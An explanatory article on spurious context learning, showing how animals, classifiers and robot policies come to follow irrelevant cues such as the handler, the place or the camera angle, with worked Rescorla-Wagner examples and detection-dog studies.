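# Spurious context learning in robots and animals: how an irrelevant cue takes control of behavior, and how to prevent, detect and repair it

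## What it means to learn the wrong cue

Spurious context learning occurs when an animal or machine learns a task by following a cue that merely accompanied the right answer, such as the trainer or the place. A detection dog may search well only for the handler who trained it, and one robot arm followed the camera angle. Performance looks sound while that cue stays the same but can collapse when it changes. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about which features of a scene an animal learns from. People who train neural networks ran into the same problem later and mostly call it dataset bias or shortcut learning.

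In a classic 1961 experiment, the psychologist George Reynolds tested two pigeons. *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015) describes his procedure. Each bird faced a key, a small lit disc that it could peck. For three minutes the key showed a white triangle on a red background, and pecking brought a reward at irregular intervals, about every three minutes on average. For another three minutes the key showed a white circle on green, and pecking brought nothing. After six sessions Reynolds stopped the rewards and showed each figure on a black background and each color without a figure. One bird pecked mainly at the triangle, and the other mainly at the red. Both rarely pecked at the circle or the green.

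Neither bird had made a mistake. *Multiple feature use in pigeons’ category discrimination* places Reynolds's design among those in which every feature predicts reward equally and perfectly, so the training gave the birds no reason to prefer shape over color. A cue is wrong only relative to what the trainer wants. If the trainer had wanted the birds to respond to triangles, the first bird would have learned the right cue and the second, which responded to red, would have learned the wrong one. The training sessions alone would not have shown which bird had learned which cue.

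Two birds are a small sample, and Vila and Monroy point out that Reynolds offered no experimental reason for the difference between them. Later work with pigeons tended to find color stronger than shape. It probably matters how noticeable a feature is. In Vila and Monroy's experiments, students had to escape from a collapsing Maya temple on a computer screen, and a colored glyph beside the exit controlled their search more than the angle of the corner did. When Vila and Monroy changed the glyph's color in a second experiment, the angle had more control. Individuals also differ, and *Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026) describes varied patterns of attention among pigeons learning categories.

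### Ignored or only unused?

A bird that pecks at red but not at the triangle in a test like Reynolds's may still have learned something about the triangle. Wilkie and Masson (1976) examined this with a more sensitive method, the resistance-to-reinforcement test. After training on the combined figure and color, the experimenter starts rewarding pecks again, now with only one component on the key, and measures how quickly the bird learns the discrimination. The bird should learn faster if it already knows something about that component. According to Vila and Monroy, the results showed that both components could control pecking.

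Kendall and Mills (1979) added a comparison with a shape that the birds had never seen. Their abstract, reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *Attention in the pigeon*, describes birds that earned food by pecking at a shape on a colored background. In the first test, these birds pecked most at the shape and color together, less at the color alone, and least at the shape on a dark key. Once pecks at a shape earned food again, they responded more to the old shape than to the new one. The old shape had therefore gained some control over their pecking, which the first test had barely shown. But birds that had seen a shape on the unrewarded color did not reliably treat it differently from a new shape.

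The first test also had a flaw. Kendall and Mills had darkened the key between periods of training, so the birds may have learned that a dark key meant no reward was available, whatever shape appeared on it. They repeated the experiment, darkening the whole chamber instead, and got essentially the same results.

When the food in a T-shaped maze is always in the white box and never in the black one, a rat often begins by turning the same way on every trial, wherever the white box is. Karl Lashley and Isadore Krechevsky held that such a rat learns nothing about brightness until its attention shifts. Sutton and Roberts, in *Attentional Processes in Compound Stimulus Processing by Pigeons*, review the experiments on this dispute and conclude that rats did learn about brightness while responding only to position. They add that animals do not learn about everything that reaches their senses. A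 test of behavior therefore identifies the cue in control at that moment, but the learner may know more about the other cue than it shows, which matters when a trainer tries to repair the behavior.

### The terms

A *policy* is the rule, learned or built in, that a learner uses to choose an action from what it observes. The *intended cue* is the feature that should determine the action, such as the target odor or the spoken instruction. An *irrelevant cue* is a feature that coincided with the right action in training but does not determine which action is right. Many irrelevant cues come from the *context*, the background features that stay constant through a training session, such as the room, the handler and the camera position. A learner has learned a *shortcut* when its policy relies on an irrelevant cue instead of the intended one.

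One way robots acquire policies is *imitation learning*, also called behavioral cloning. A person demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot, and training adjusts the policy until it predicts the demonstrator's actions from what the robot's sensors recorded at the time. The policy can come to depend on anything in the recording that helps the prediction, including things the demonstrator never looked at.

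In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. Training an animal with food works on broadly the same principle. In both cases, a shortcut can form around any feature that predicts which action will be rewarded.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model. It turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into movements. Developers usually train VLAs by imitation. The instruction is a few words long and the images contain the whole scene, so the model can predict the right movement from many features besides the instruction.

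### The problem in symbols

Let T be the task specified by the intended cue, and let Z be an irrelevant cue. The right action, a(T), depends only on T. Suppose that in training each task always came with its own value of Z. Then a policy that identifies the task from the intended cue and a policy that infers it from Z would both take the right action in every training situation. They would fit the data equally well, with the same reward or the same prediction error. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, and a held-out set (examples kept back from training for a later check) cannot either if it comes from the same sessions.

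Usually the match is imperfect. Take two tasks, and let ρ be the share of trials on which Z points to the right one. Let s be the probability that the learner follows Z on a trial where the two cues disagree, and suppose that otherwise it follows T. It errs only when the cues disagree and it follows Z, so

accuracy = 1 − s(1 − ρ).

When ρ = 1, accuracy is 100 percent whatever the value of s. When ρ = 0.95, a learner that always follows the irrelevant cue still scores 95 percent, which many trainers would accept. If that learner moves, with its policy unchanged, to a place where Z varies at random and ρ falls to 0.5, its score falls to 50 percent. If the new place reverses the pairing, so that ρ = 0, the same policy gets everything wrong.

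### The crossed test

The formula also shows that s can be measured by making the cues disagree on purpose. A *crossed test* pairs the intended cue of one task with the irrelevant cue of another. Suppose a robot arm's demonstrators always recorded "pick up the cup" at a wooden table and "pick up the bowl" at a white one. The test needs both a cup and a bowl within reach in all four combinations of instruction and table, because a robot that can reach only a cup can't show which object it would choose.

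| | Wooden table | White table |
|---|---|---|
| **"Pick up the cup"** | Trained pairing. Either policy takes the cup. | Crossed. A policy that follows the instruction takes the cup; one that follows the table takes the bowl. |
| **"Pick up the bowl"** | Crossed. A policy that follows the instruction takes the bowl; one that follows the table takes the cup. | Trained pairing. Either policy takes the bowl. |

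The *shortcut rate* is the share of crossed trials in which the learner's action matches the irrelevant cue. It estimates s directly if the learner always follows one cue or the other. But a learner that guesses will have a shortcut rate of about 50 percent, and so will a rat that always turns right if the experimenter varies the sides at random. Scores on the trained pairings distinguish these cases from a learner that follows the instruction half the time and the table half the time. That learner scores 100 percent on the trained pairings, while a guesser scores about 50 percent.

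Reynolds showed his birds each feature alone. A triangle on a black key looks unlike anything in training, and an animal may respond less simply because the display is strange. A crossed display keeps both kinds of feature present. When Kendall and Mills used such displays, their birds followed color rather than shape. The birds pecked little at the rewarded shape on the unrewarded color. When the unrewarded shape appeared on the rewarded color, the birds trained with that shape kept pecking.

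### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a detection dog with an excellent training record finds nothing at a new site. It may have been following the wrong cue, such as the smell of the containers that held the training samples. It may know the target odor but be too frightened by the noise to search. Or it may never have had the skill, because the trainer ran few trials and counted lucky alerts as finds. Its score at the new site would be the same in each case. But a dog that follows the wrong cue needs training in which that cue no longer predicts the target odor, a frightened dog needs time to get used to the place, and an unskilled dog needs to learn the task.

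Retesting in the old training room can identify a dog that never had the skill, because it does badly there too, given enough fresh trials and strict scoring. But the dog with the shortcut and the frightened dog both recover, since the old room brings back both the container smell and the calm. To tell these two apart, it is better to run the crossed test in the familiar room and change only the suspected cue. A dog with a shortcut then acts readily but goes to the wrong thing. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic while watching his questioner, had a shortcut of this kind. An animal that has lost motivation is slow, does not respond, or refuses other easy things it knows well, and it often improves with time in the new place without further training on the task.

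A robot arm may hover or barely move when its policy receives an unfamiliar image, which resembles a loss of motivation in an animal. An evaluator who records only success or failure will count this as the same failure as reaching for the wrong object. Recording what the arm did takes little effort and distinguishes the two. The failures can also occur together, so finding one does not rule out the others.

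### Two famous stories

In the most popular anecdote about wrong cues, the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network performs perfectly, even on photographs held back from training, but then fails on new ones. All the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

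Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of versions of the tank story and found no original source. The versions disagree about the decade, the army, the landscape, the number of photographs and whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather. One person remembered hearing it in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the speakers were probably Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the company Philco-Ford. Their group's processing removed overall brightness from its aerial photographs, but the Army then classified the final reports, so no public rebuttal followed. The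 link between Fredkin's remark and that project is a good conjecture, but it is much more certain that nobody has ever documented the failure itself.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has described a project to recognize 54 classes of insects from photographs. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one box at a time, and each box held one class. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier learned to identify the classes by the bubbles, with surprising accuracy. The team discovered this from a saliency map, which marks the pixels that influenced a decision. Dietterich's advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". Another well-known example, the network that told wolves from dogs by the snow, is real but misremembered. Its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

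Branwen grants that the underlying problem is real but thinks people overrate it. Modern image classifiers learn from huge collections by many photographers, standard training methods randomly alter brightness and color, and each error a system makes in use provides a new counterexample. He cites a comparison by Torralba and Efros (2011) in which a car classifier's score fell from 57 to 36 percent when it was tested on another collection's pictures, a clear loss but well short of total failure. He worries more about systems that competently pursue a badly chosen goal, a problem that better data would not fix.

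This argument is persuasive for large image collections but less so for a robot or a dog. It depends mostly on varied training, and a laboratory where two people record every demonstration at one bench provides very little variety. Errors after training help only if someone notices them, works out the cause and trains again.

Branwen's list of real cases opens with a doubtful one. The Red Army trained dogs to carry explosives under tanks by hiding their food there. By the usual account, the trainers used Soviet diesel tanks, and in battle the dogs ran to the familiar smell of Soviet tanks and passed by the German ones, which burned gasoline. Tank Archives (2014) presents an archival document that contradicts this account. According to the document, the trainers used obsolete gasoline tanks and began long before the German invasion. A reader objected that most Soviet tanks in 1941 were those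 same obsolete models. If so, the dogs could still have run to their own side, though not because of diesel. TheTVDB's *Soviet Anti-Tanks Dogs* carries a summary of a 2021 video based on Soviet and German sources, in which the video's maker calls the claim about diesel smell or sound "mostly hogwash". This summary is weak evidence, but together with the document it is enough reason not to present the diesel story as fact.

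According to accounts of the first dogs at the front, in the late summer of 1941, the dogs had practiced on tanks that stood still and did not fire. In the field they would not dive under moving tanks, and gunfire drove many of them back to the Soviet trenches. Of 30 dogs, four set off their charges near German tanks and six blew up on their return. Fear and a lack of practice with moving, firing tanks are enough to explain these results, without assuming that the dogs confused Soviet and German tanks.

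## How training gives an irrelevant cue control

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how much an animal learns about each of several cues that appear together. The rule fails in some cases, but it shows how a cue with no bearing on the task can come to control most of the behavior. On each trial, the strength of every cue that is present changes by

ΔV = α(R − ΣV).

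V is the strength of one cue, or how much it adds to the animal's expectation of reward, and ΔV is the change in V on this trial. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1, higher for cues that are easier to notice. The outcome R is 1 if the reward comes and 0 if it does not. ΣV, the summed strength of all the cues present, is the reward the animal expects. The difference R − ΣV is the *prediction error*. Cues that are absent on a trial keep their strength.

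All the cues present share one prediction error. Once they together fully predict the reward, the error is zero and none of them gains more strength, as Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) point out in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*. A cue can therefore fail to gain strength because another cue already predicts the reward.

Suppose a trainer always wears the same bright jacket when rewarding a dog for going to a particular object. The object is the intended cue. The jacket is irrelevant, but the dog notices it more easily, so in this example we assign it an invented learning rate of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the object. Both cues start with a strength of zero.

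| After trial | Object | Jacket | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.588 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.248 | 0.745 | 0.006 |

Each trial removes 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 of the remaining error, so 0.6ⁿ of the original error is left after n trials. The jacket gains three times as much strength as the object on each trial, so the object settles at 0.25 and the jacket at 0.75. By then the dog fully expects the reward, and its performance in training looks normal. If the trainer takes the jacket off, the expectation falls to 0.25. If response is proportional to strength, a quarter of the response is left. Psychologists call this *overshadowing*. When two cues are trained together, the more noticeable one reduces what the animal learns about the other.

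Now suppose the dog had already learned to expect a reward from anyone in that jacket, so that the jacket's strength was 1 before the object appeared. The error on the first trial with both cues is 1 − 1 = 0, so the object gains 0.1 × 0 = 0. It gains nothing on later trials either. This is *blocking*, in which a cue that already predicts the outcome prevents learning about a cue added later. Blocking is partial if the dog has had only four trials with the jacket alone. The jacket's strength is then 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, and the two cues share the remaining 0.24. The object ends with a quarter of that, 0.06.

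### Kamin's rats

The rule was partly an attempt to explain blocking, which was already known. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. Then, while they were pressing, he gave a three-minute signal that ended in a brief electric shock. A rat that fears the signal stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear with a suppression ratio. This is the number of presses during the signal divided by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means that the signal had no effect, and a ratio near zero means that the rat almost stopped pressing. The signal was a light, a noise or both together, and the test was the first presentation of the light alone after training.

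| Training | Median ratio to the light |
|---|---|
| Light and noise together, 8 trials | .05 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then light and noise together, 8 trials | .45 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | .44 |
| Light and noise together, 8 trials, then noise alone, 16 trials | .25 |

Rats that had first learned about the noise showed almost no fear of the light. The light had come before a shock eight times in their training, yet they behaved like rats that had never seen it in training. The last group had the same trials as this blocked group in a different order, so the number of shocks cannot explain the difference between them. The last group had also gone four days without seeing the light, which would tend to weaken its fear of the light.

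Kamin's companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, covers work with more than a thousand rats. Blocking also occurred when the light came first and the noise second. Tripling the trials with both cues from 8 to 24 left the ratio at .45, which fits the rule, since extra trials add no learning when there is no error. With only four trials of noise beforehand, the ratio was .26, showing partial blocking, as in the jacket example.

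Kamin proposed that an animal learns only when the outcome surprises it. He tested this by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he added the light. Blocking largely disappeared, with a ratio of .14, compared with .36 when the shock was strong from the start. In the rule, a stronger shock raises R, so there is an error again and the light gains a share of it.

Blocking was not quite complete. When Kamin later trained rats with the light alone, previously blocked rats learned to fear it a little faster than rats that had never seen it. Rats that had seen the light with the noise only once learned just as fast as those that had seen it eight times, so all of the small gain came from the first trial with both cues. On that trial the rats also pressed the lever slightly more than they had during the noise alone, so they had noticed the light, and they probably expected the shock a little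 less than usual.

The same report contains a clear case of overshadowing. Kamin paired the light with a faint noise of 50 decibels instead of his usual 80. After eight trials the ratio was .03 to the light and .42 to the noise, although rats could learn about the faint noise when it came alone. With the louder noise, rats learned about both cues. When Kamin repeated the experiment with a 4-milliampere shock, overshadowing disappeared and the rats stopped pressing when either cue came on. He concluded that overshadowing depends on how fast the animal learns about each cue, not on loudness or brightness as such. Under a strong shock, it learns about every cue within a few trials. A strong shock may also make even a small share of the total enough to stop a rat from pressing.

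Overshadowing also varies with other conditions. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list experiments with rats in which it shrank with longer training, longer cues, shorter gaps between trials or a weaker link between cue and outcome. The effect of longer training conflicts with the rule, which predicts that the split between object and jacket stays at 0.25 and 0.75 once the error reaches zero. A trainer can therefore use the calculated shares to judge which cue is likely to gain more control, but not to measure how much control each cue has.

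### Fifteen attempts that found no blocking

Blocking became a standard test for theories of learning, and researchers reported it in people, rabbits, honey bees and snails. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) sought a reliable procedure for studying it in rodents but reported 15 experiments without a significant blocking effect. They tested mice and rats in Leuven and Los Angeles, using shock or food as the outcome. One group first learned that cue A predicted the outcome, and the other learned that cue B did. Both groups then received A together with a new cue, X, and were tested with X alone. Blocking would mean a weaker response to X in the group first trained with A.

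The last experiment was an exact replication of a published experiment that had shown blocking, with 60 rats and a plan registered in advance. It had a better than 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the published size, but detected none. Across all 15 experiments, the data were nearly eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was (a Bayes factor of 0.13). Maes and colleagues argued that blocking depends on conditions nobody has yet identified, and that journals may have published the successes more readily than the failures. They also criticized the control groups in earlier work, including Kamin's main control group, which had no training before the two cues appeared together and so received fewer shocks. That criticism does not apply to Kamin's reversed-order group, which also feared the light more than the blocked group did.

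Seraganian (2022) defends the effect in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, building on an earlier reply by Fabian Soto. In ten of the experiments by Maes and colleagues, A and X were both sounds. An animal that hears them as similar will respond to X because of what it learned about A, and this can hide blocking. In three others, the control group barely responded to X, so there was little response for blocking to reduce. Maes and colleagues also averaged over several unrewarded test trials, during which the groups would tend to converge, while Kamin used only the first trial.

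Maes and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They repeated their analysis on the six experiments in which responding was neither too low nor too high to show a difference, and the data still favored no blocking by five to one. But five of those six experiments used sounds for both cues, so this analysis does not answer the objection about similarity. The sixth used lights for A and B and a tone for X, and its result leaned toward blocking but was not statistically significant.

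The defense also has a weak point. In the first experiment, with lights as A and B and a pulsing tone as X, both groups of mice stopped almost completely for the tone. Seraganian attributes this to the tone being so noticeable that it overshadowed the lights. But under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a new cue gains no strength once the old one fully predicts the shock, no matter how noticeable the new one is. The explanation therefore works only if the first stage of training was incomplete. Maes and colleagues had no record of responses during that stage, but inferred from a similar experiment that it was complete.

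Blocking probably occurs, since Kamin's differences were very large and many laboratories have found it, but it is less dependable than textbooks suggest. Teaching the object thoroughly before the jacket appears may therefore not keep the jacket from gaining control.

### When the cues sometimes come apart

In the jacket example so far, the dog never sees the object without the jacket. Suppose the trainer leaves the jacket off on a share p of trials, and the object still brings the reward. The strengths of 0.25 and 0.75 are no longer stable, because the dog now expects too little reward when the object appears alone. The error is zero on both kinds of trial only when the object has a strength of 1 and the jacket has a strength of 0. The dog therefore eventually learns to rely on the object alone, but this can be slow.

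Let u = 1 − V(object) be the object's shortfall, which is the error on a trial without the jacket. Initially, u is 0.75. On each trial without the jacket, the object gains 0.1u. When the jacket returns, the two strengths add up to 1 + 0.1u, and over the next few trials the rule removes the excess over 1. A quarter comes off the object and three quarters off the jacket, in proportion to their learning rates, which leaves the object with a net gain of 0.075u. Each trial without the jacket thus removes 7.5 percent of the shortfall, and an average trial removes about 0.075p of it. The shortfall halves every ln 2 ÷ 0.075p trials, or about 185 trials when p = 0.05.

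This shortcut in the arithmetic assumes that the excess is gone before the next trial without the jacket, which is no longer true when such trials are common. For the exact result, write J for the jacket's strength. The error with both cues present is 1 − V(object) − J = u − J, so the average changes per trial are

Δu = −0.1[pu + (1 − p)(u − J)]

ΔJ = 0.3(1 − p)(u − J).

These two equations have solutions that shrink by a fixed fraction k on every trial, where

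k² − (0.4 − 0.3p)k + 0.03p(1 − p) = 0.

The larger root describes the quick adjustment of the total, and the smaller root the slow transfer of strength from jacket to object. For p = 0.05 the smaller root is 0.0037, so the shortfall halves about every 185 trials. For p = 0.5 it is 0.035, so the shortfall halves about every 20 trials.

Bringing the object from 0.25 to 0.9 takes about 540 trials at p = 0.05 and about 55 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.05, 95 percent of the trials show the jacket and the dog predicts them almost perfectly, so a trainer who looks only at average performance will see very little wrong. The absolute numbers depend on the invented rates, and a robot's training program may use each recording many times. But the ratio matters in practice, because a few exceptions in the data can be enough in principle and still have little effect by the time training stops.

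Trials that show the jacket with no object and no reward also help, because they lower the jacket's strength directly. Animals get some of this exposure without planning. Paskewitz and colleagues include the context as a cue in their simulations, and it loses strength between trials, when the animal is in the chamber and nothing happens. Robot demonstrations often have no such intervals, because the operator records only while the task is under way.

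### When one cue is the better predictor

An irrelevant cue can also lose control because another cue predicts the outcome better. Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price showed this effect, called *relative validity*, in 1968. In a jacket version of their experiment, the trainer wears the jacket on every trial and presents one of two objects. For one group of animals, the first object always brings a reward and the second never does. For the other group, each object brings a reward half the time. The jacket therefore comes before a reward on half the trials in both groups. In the actual experiment, the animals responded less to the shared cue when the other cues reliably predicted whether a reward would come, so their response didn't depend only on how often the shared cue was paired with reward.

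*Effect of Relative Stimulus Validity*, from the State University of New York at Binghamton, reports the same effect in rats, measured by how much a cue interrupted their licking. Murphy, Baker and Fouquet found it with food rewards, both when the food followed the cue regardless of what the rats did and when the rats had to act to get it. They also found some evidence that the context itself lost control in this way. Making the intended cue more reliable can therefore weaken the control that the room or the jacket has over behavior, even if neither changes.

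The Rescorla-Wagner rule only partly explains relative validity. In the simple form used here, with equal learning rates for all the cues, the shared cue ends with a strength of one third in both groups, so the rule predicts no difference. In the original version, the learning rate also depends on the outcome. If the rate on unrewarded trials is half that on rewarded ones, the shared cue ends at 0.33 when the objects are informative and 0.44 when they are not, a difference in the observed direction. But Murphy and colleagues compared two ways of making the other cues informative and found that both reduced responding to the shared cue equally, whereas the rule predicts unequal effects.

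### A choice the data leave open

When two cues always appear together in training, as they did for Reynolds's pigeons, the training does not determine which one the learner will follow. Under the rule, any two strengths that add up to 1 predict every such trial perfectly, so something other than the data must determine which strengths the learner ends up with.

The rule shows what that is. If the cues start at any strengths with a total below 1, then

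final strength of object = starting strength + ¼ × (1 − starting total).

The fraction ¼ comes from the learning rates, which depend on how noticeable each cue is. The starting strengths come from earlier learning. In overshadowing, both cues start at zero, and in blocking, the jacket starts at 1. If the dog had already learned about the object from another trainer, so that the object started at 0.6 and the jacket at zero, the object would end at 0.7.

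Machine learning has the same problem. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note that a limited data set often leaves several hypotheses that fit equally well, and that a model tends to settle on a simple one. The model's design also matters, because its built-in assumptions make the problem worse if they happen to suit the irrelevant cue. A convolutional network, an image model that applies the same small filters across the whole picture, has a built-in bias toward local patterns. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has weaker built-in assumptions and needs more data.

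### From the rule to neural networks

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is also a standard method for training a linear model, a model that predicts by adding up weighted inputs. Braun (2020), in *Lecture 9*, writes the prediction as v = w · u, where u records which events occurred and w holds their weights, and the error as δ = r − v, where r is the reward. To train such a model by gradient descent, one moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error δ²/2. The slope of δ²/2 with respect to one weight is −δu, so the step is

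Δw = εδu,

where ε is the step size. For a cue that is present, u = 1, and this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with one learning rate for all cues. Mondragón, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *SSCC TD*, refer to it as the delta rule.

Learning rates differ when some inputs vary more than others. Suppose the jacket's input is √3 (about 1.73) when the jacket is present, and the object's input is 1 when the object is present. The larger input makes the jacket's weight change more at each step and makes each unit of that weight contribute more to the prediction, so the jacket's contribution grows √3 × √3 = 3 times as fast. With ε = 0.1, the effective rates are 0.1 for the object and 0.3 for the jacket, as in the example. This is why a linear model learns high-variance features first. For example, a large patch of color that changes between tasks will gain weight before a small detail that changes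 just as reliably.

The likeness to deep networks has two limits. First, a linear model can only add the weights of the cues present. If a light brings food and a tone brings food but the two together bring nothing, no pair of weights fits all three cases. Animals can learn this, and Mondragón and colleagues describe the usual fix, which treats the combination as an extra cue with its own strength. A deep network can form such combinations itself. Second, the rule explains only some forms of renewal, the return of an extinguished response when the context changes.

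The other limit is that a linear model takes its features as given, while a deep network has to build them. In a deep network, a cue's strength is a product of weights in successive layers. In the smallest case, each cue has two weights, a and b, and its strength is ab. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so a cue that is already strong gains faster. Suppose both cues start at a strength of 0.01, with a and b equal, and the jacket still has three times the object's learning rate. With small steps, the object ends at about 0.05, compared with 0.25 in the linear model. A modest difference in how easily the network learns two features can therefore lead it to rely almost completely on one of them.

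Experiments with real networks give similar results. Ye and colleagues, citing Shah and colleagues (2020) and Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), describe a *simplicity bias*, in which deep networks tend to favor simple patterns such as the background over complex ones such as an object's shape, even when both predict the answer equally well. In one case they cite, networks trained to recognize pneumonia relied on metal markers in the X-rays, which differed between hospitals, instead of on signs of the disease. The size of the training steps also matters. Large steps tend to favor simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier for the network to learn complex patterns and to memorize.

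This evidence is reasonably strong for image classifiers, though most of it dates from 2023 or earlier. It is weaker for the large pretrained models on which developers now build robot policies. These models have already learned many features, including complex ones, so a feature that is hard to learn from scratch may be easy for them to use. They may also differ in which features they use most readily. The bias favors simple features whether or not they are relevant to the task. If the task is to pick up the red cup and the table's texture varies, the cup's color may be the simplest feature in the scene, and the bias then helps the robot learn the right cue.

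## Listing what the trainer, the place and the materials give away

A trainer can do little about how noticeable a smell is to a dog, but can work out which features will predict the reward. The first step is to list these features before training starts. The list should include everything that will differ between rewarded and unrewarded trials, and everything that will stay constant in training but change in use.

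Cues that differ between boxes and cues that are present throughout a search can cause different failures. Suppose a trainer wears gloves to put the explosive in its box and never touches the empty boxes. The dog can then learn to choose the box that smells of gloves instead of the one that smells of explosive. It can't use the trainer's presence to choose a box, because she is there at every box. But she is also there every time the dog earns a reward, so it may learn that searching is rewarded only when she is around. Comparing whole searches as well as single boxes helps to identify this second kind of cue. For example, a dog may find targets in one building every week and never find any in another.

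### The trainer

Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018), in *You Are Not My Handler!*, measured what happens when a stranger takes over as a dog's handler. They trained nine dogs, five days a week for three months, to find Bengal tiger droppings for a food reward. For the test, they laid lines of 18 bricks in a cattle paddock. In each line, two bricks held tiger droppings, nine held droppings from cows or a small marsupial, four held empty vials and three held nothing.

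Each dog searched eight lines with the woman who had trained it and eight with a woman it first met when testing began. That made 144 samples with each handler, 16 of them targets. The two women were similar in height, build and experience. The stranger had received notes on each dog and had practiced with the dogs for about half an hour. Neither woman knew where the targets were.

The dogs found an average of 85 percent of the targets with their trainer and 48 percent with the stranger. Three dogs found every target with both women. Three others did worse with the stranger but still found some. The remaining three, which had found 15, 12 and 6 of the 16 targets with their trainer, found none with the stranger.

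A trainer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed most of this. Let π be the share of samples that are targets. Sensitivity is the share of targets that the dog finds, and specificity is the share of other samples that it correctly ignores. Then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

With 2 targets among 18 bricks, the proportion of targets, π, is 1/9. A dog that never responds has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its accuracy is 8/9, or 89 percent. The published scores give an average accuracy of 96 percent with the trainer and 93 percent with the stranger. One Labrador went from six finds to none, but its accuracy fell only from 91 to 89 percent. Accuracy becomes even less informative as targets become rarer. If one car in 500 contains a bomb, a dog that never responds is right 99.8 percent of the time. Finds and false alerts therefore need to be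 recorded separately.

The dogs clearly depended on their trainer for something, but she was not showing them the right brick, even unconsciously, because she didn't know which it was. An observer who did know walked behind both handlers, so the observer's presence can't explain the difference between them. With the stranger, the dogs seem to have lost motivation rather than confidently followed a wrong cue. They made fewer false alerts with her than with the trainer (15 against 31, calculated from the published percentages). They also spent less time sniffing along the line and more time ignoring her to smell or look at other things, and they lowered their tails more. The more time a dog spent distracted, the fewer targets it found (a correlation of −0.92).

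Jamieson and colleagues suspect that the dogs missed their bond with the trainer. The trainer may instead have become a cue for food, since she was present during three months of rewarded searches. The results fit either explanation. A test with a kennel worker whom the dogs know and like, but who has never taken them on a search, could separate the two. The dogs should search fairly well if a bond with the handler matters, but badly if they have learned to expect food only on searches with the trainer.

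The order of testing complicates both explanations. Five dogs worked with the trainer for the first two days of testing and then with the stranger, and four did the reverse. Adding up the scores of the individual dogs gives these totals:

| | First two days | Last two days |
|---|---|---|
| **Five dogs that began with the trainer** | Trainer: 74 of 80 targets (93%) | Stranger: 61 of 80 (76%) |
| **Four dogs that began with the stranger** | Stranger: 8 of 64 (13%) | Trainer: 49 of 64 (77%) |

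The three dogs that found nothing with the stranger had all started with her. In the last two days, the dogs working with the stranger did as well as those working with the trainer. A new person may do the most harm when the dog is also new to the test, or the dogs may have needed a few days to get used to her. With so few dogs, the difference could also come partly from which dogs were in each group. The study had only one trainer and one stranger, so another pair might have given a larger or smaller effect.

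Handlers report something similar in *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed handlers of explosives dogs in the United States and interviewed others during field trials. One handler said that a firearm works the same for whoever holds it, but that his dog would not give full effort for another handler. Many thought their dogs did better on the second day of the trial, once they were used to the surroundings. These are impressions, but they agree with the Jamieson results. The handler belongs on the list whether the cause is a bond or a learned expectation, because many dogs change handlers. Jamieson and colleagues mention that the Belgian military considers a dog team fully operational two weeks after such a change.

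### The place

Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel (2005), in *The role of context specificity in learning*, showed how quickly dogs learn where searching is worthwhile. In their first experiment, seven highly trained explosives-detection dogs searched two very similar paths in alternation. Path A always had five hidden explosives and path B never had any. Within a few sessions, the dogs searched less on path B, while their searching on path A did not decline.

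In the second experiment the dogs searched only path B, where the researchers now hid one explosive every fourth day. The dogs were less likely to find it than the explosives in the first experiment. To test whether this was because targets were now so rare, the third experiment used the same schedule on a new path, C, which closely resembled the others. There the dogs searched with more motivation and found the explosive more often than they had on path B. The drop was therefore specific to the path they had learned was empty, and not a sign that they had forgotten the odor or lost interest in searching generally.

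In the last experiment, the researchers tried to undo this by hiding one explosive on path B every day for 12 days, but the dogs did not regain the motivation they had shown on new paths or on paths where they usually found explosives. Rare targets cannot explain this either, because path C had only one explosive every four days.

Judged by their own experience, the dogs made no mistake when they stopped searching path B. The path was empty, and they learned this from the evidence without wrongly extending it to path C. A dog also loses nothing when it misses a bomb it didn't know about. The path is an irrelevant cue only because the trainer wants the dog to search every path as though it might contain a bomb, since a single miss could kill people. The path was a perfect predictor in training, and it would be nearly perfect in real work, because most places that dogs search contain no explosives.

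Simple counting could produce much of the failed retraining. Suppose a dog estimates the chance of a find on a path as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k finds in n searches. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 50 percent for a new path. After 20 empty searches (an invented number), the estimate is 1/22, or about 5 percent. If the dog then finds an explosive on each of the next 12 days, the estimate rises to 13/34, or about 38 percent, which is still lower than for a new path. The dog would need 20 finds in a row after the empty searches to get back to 50 percent.

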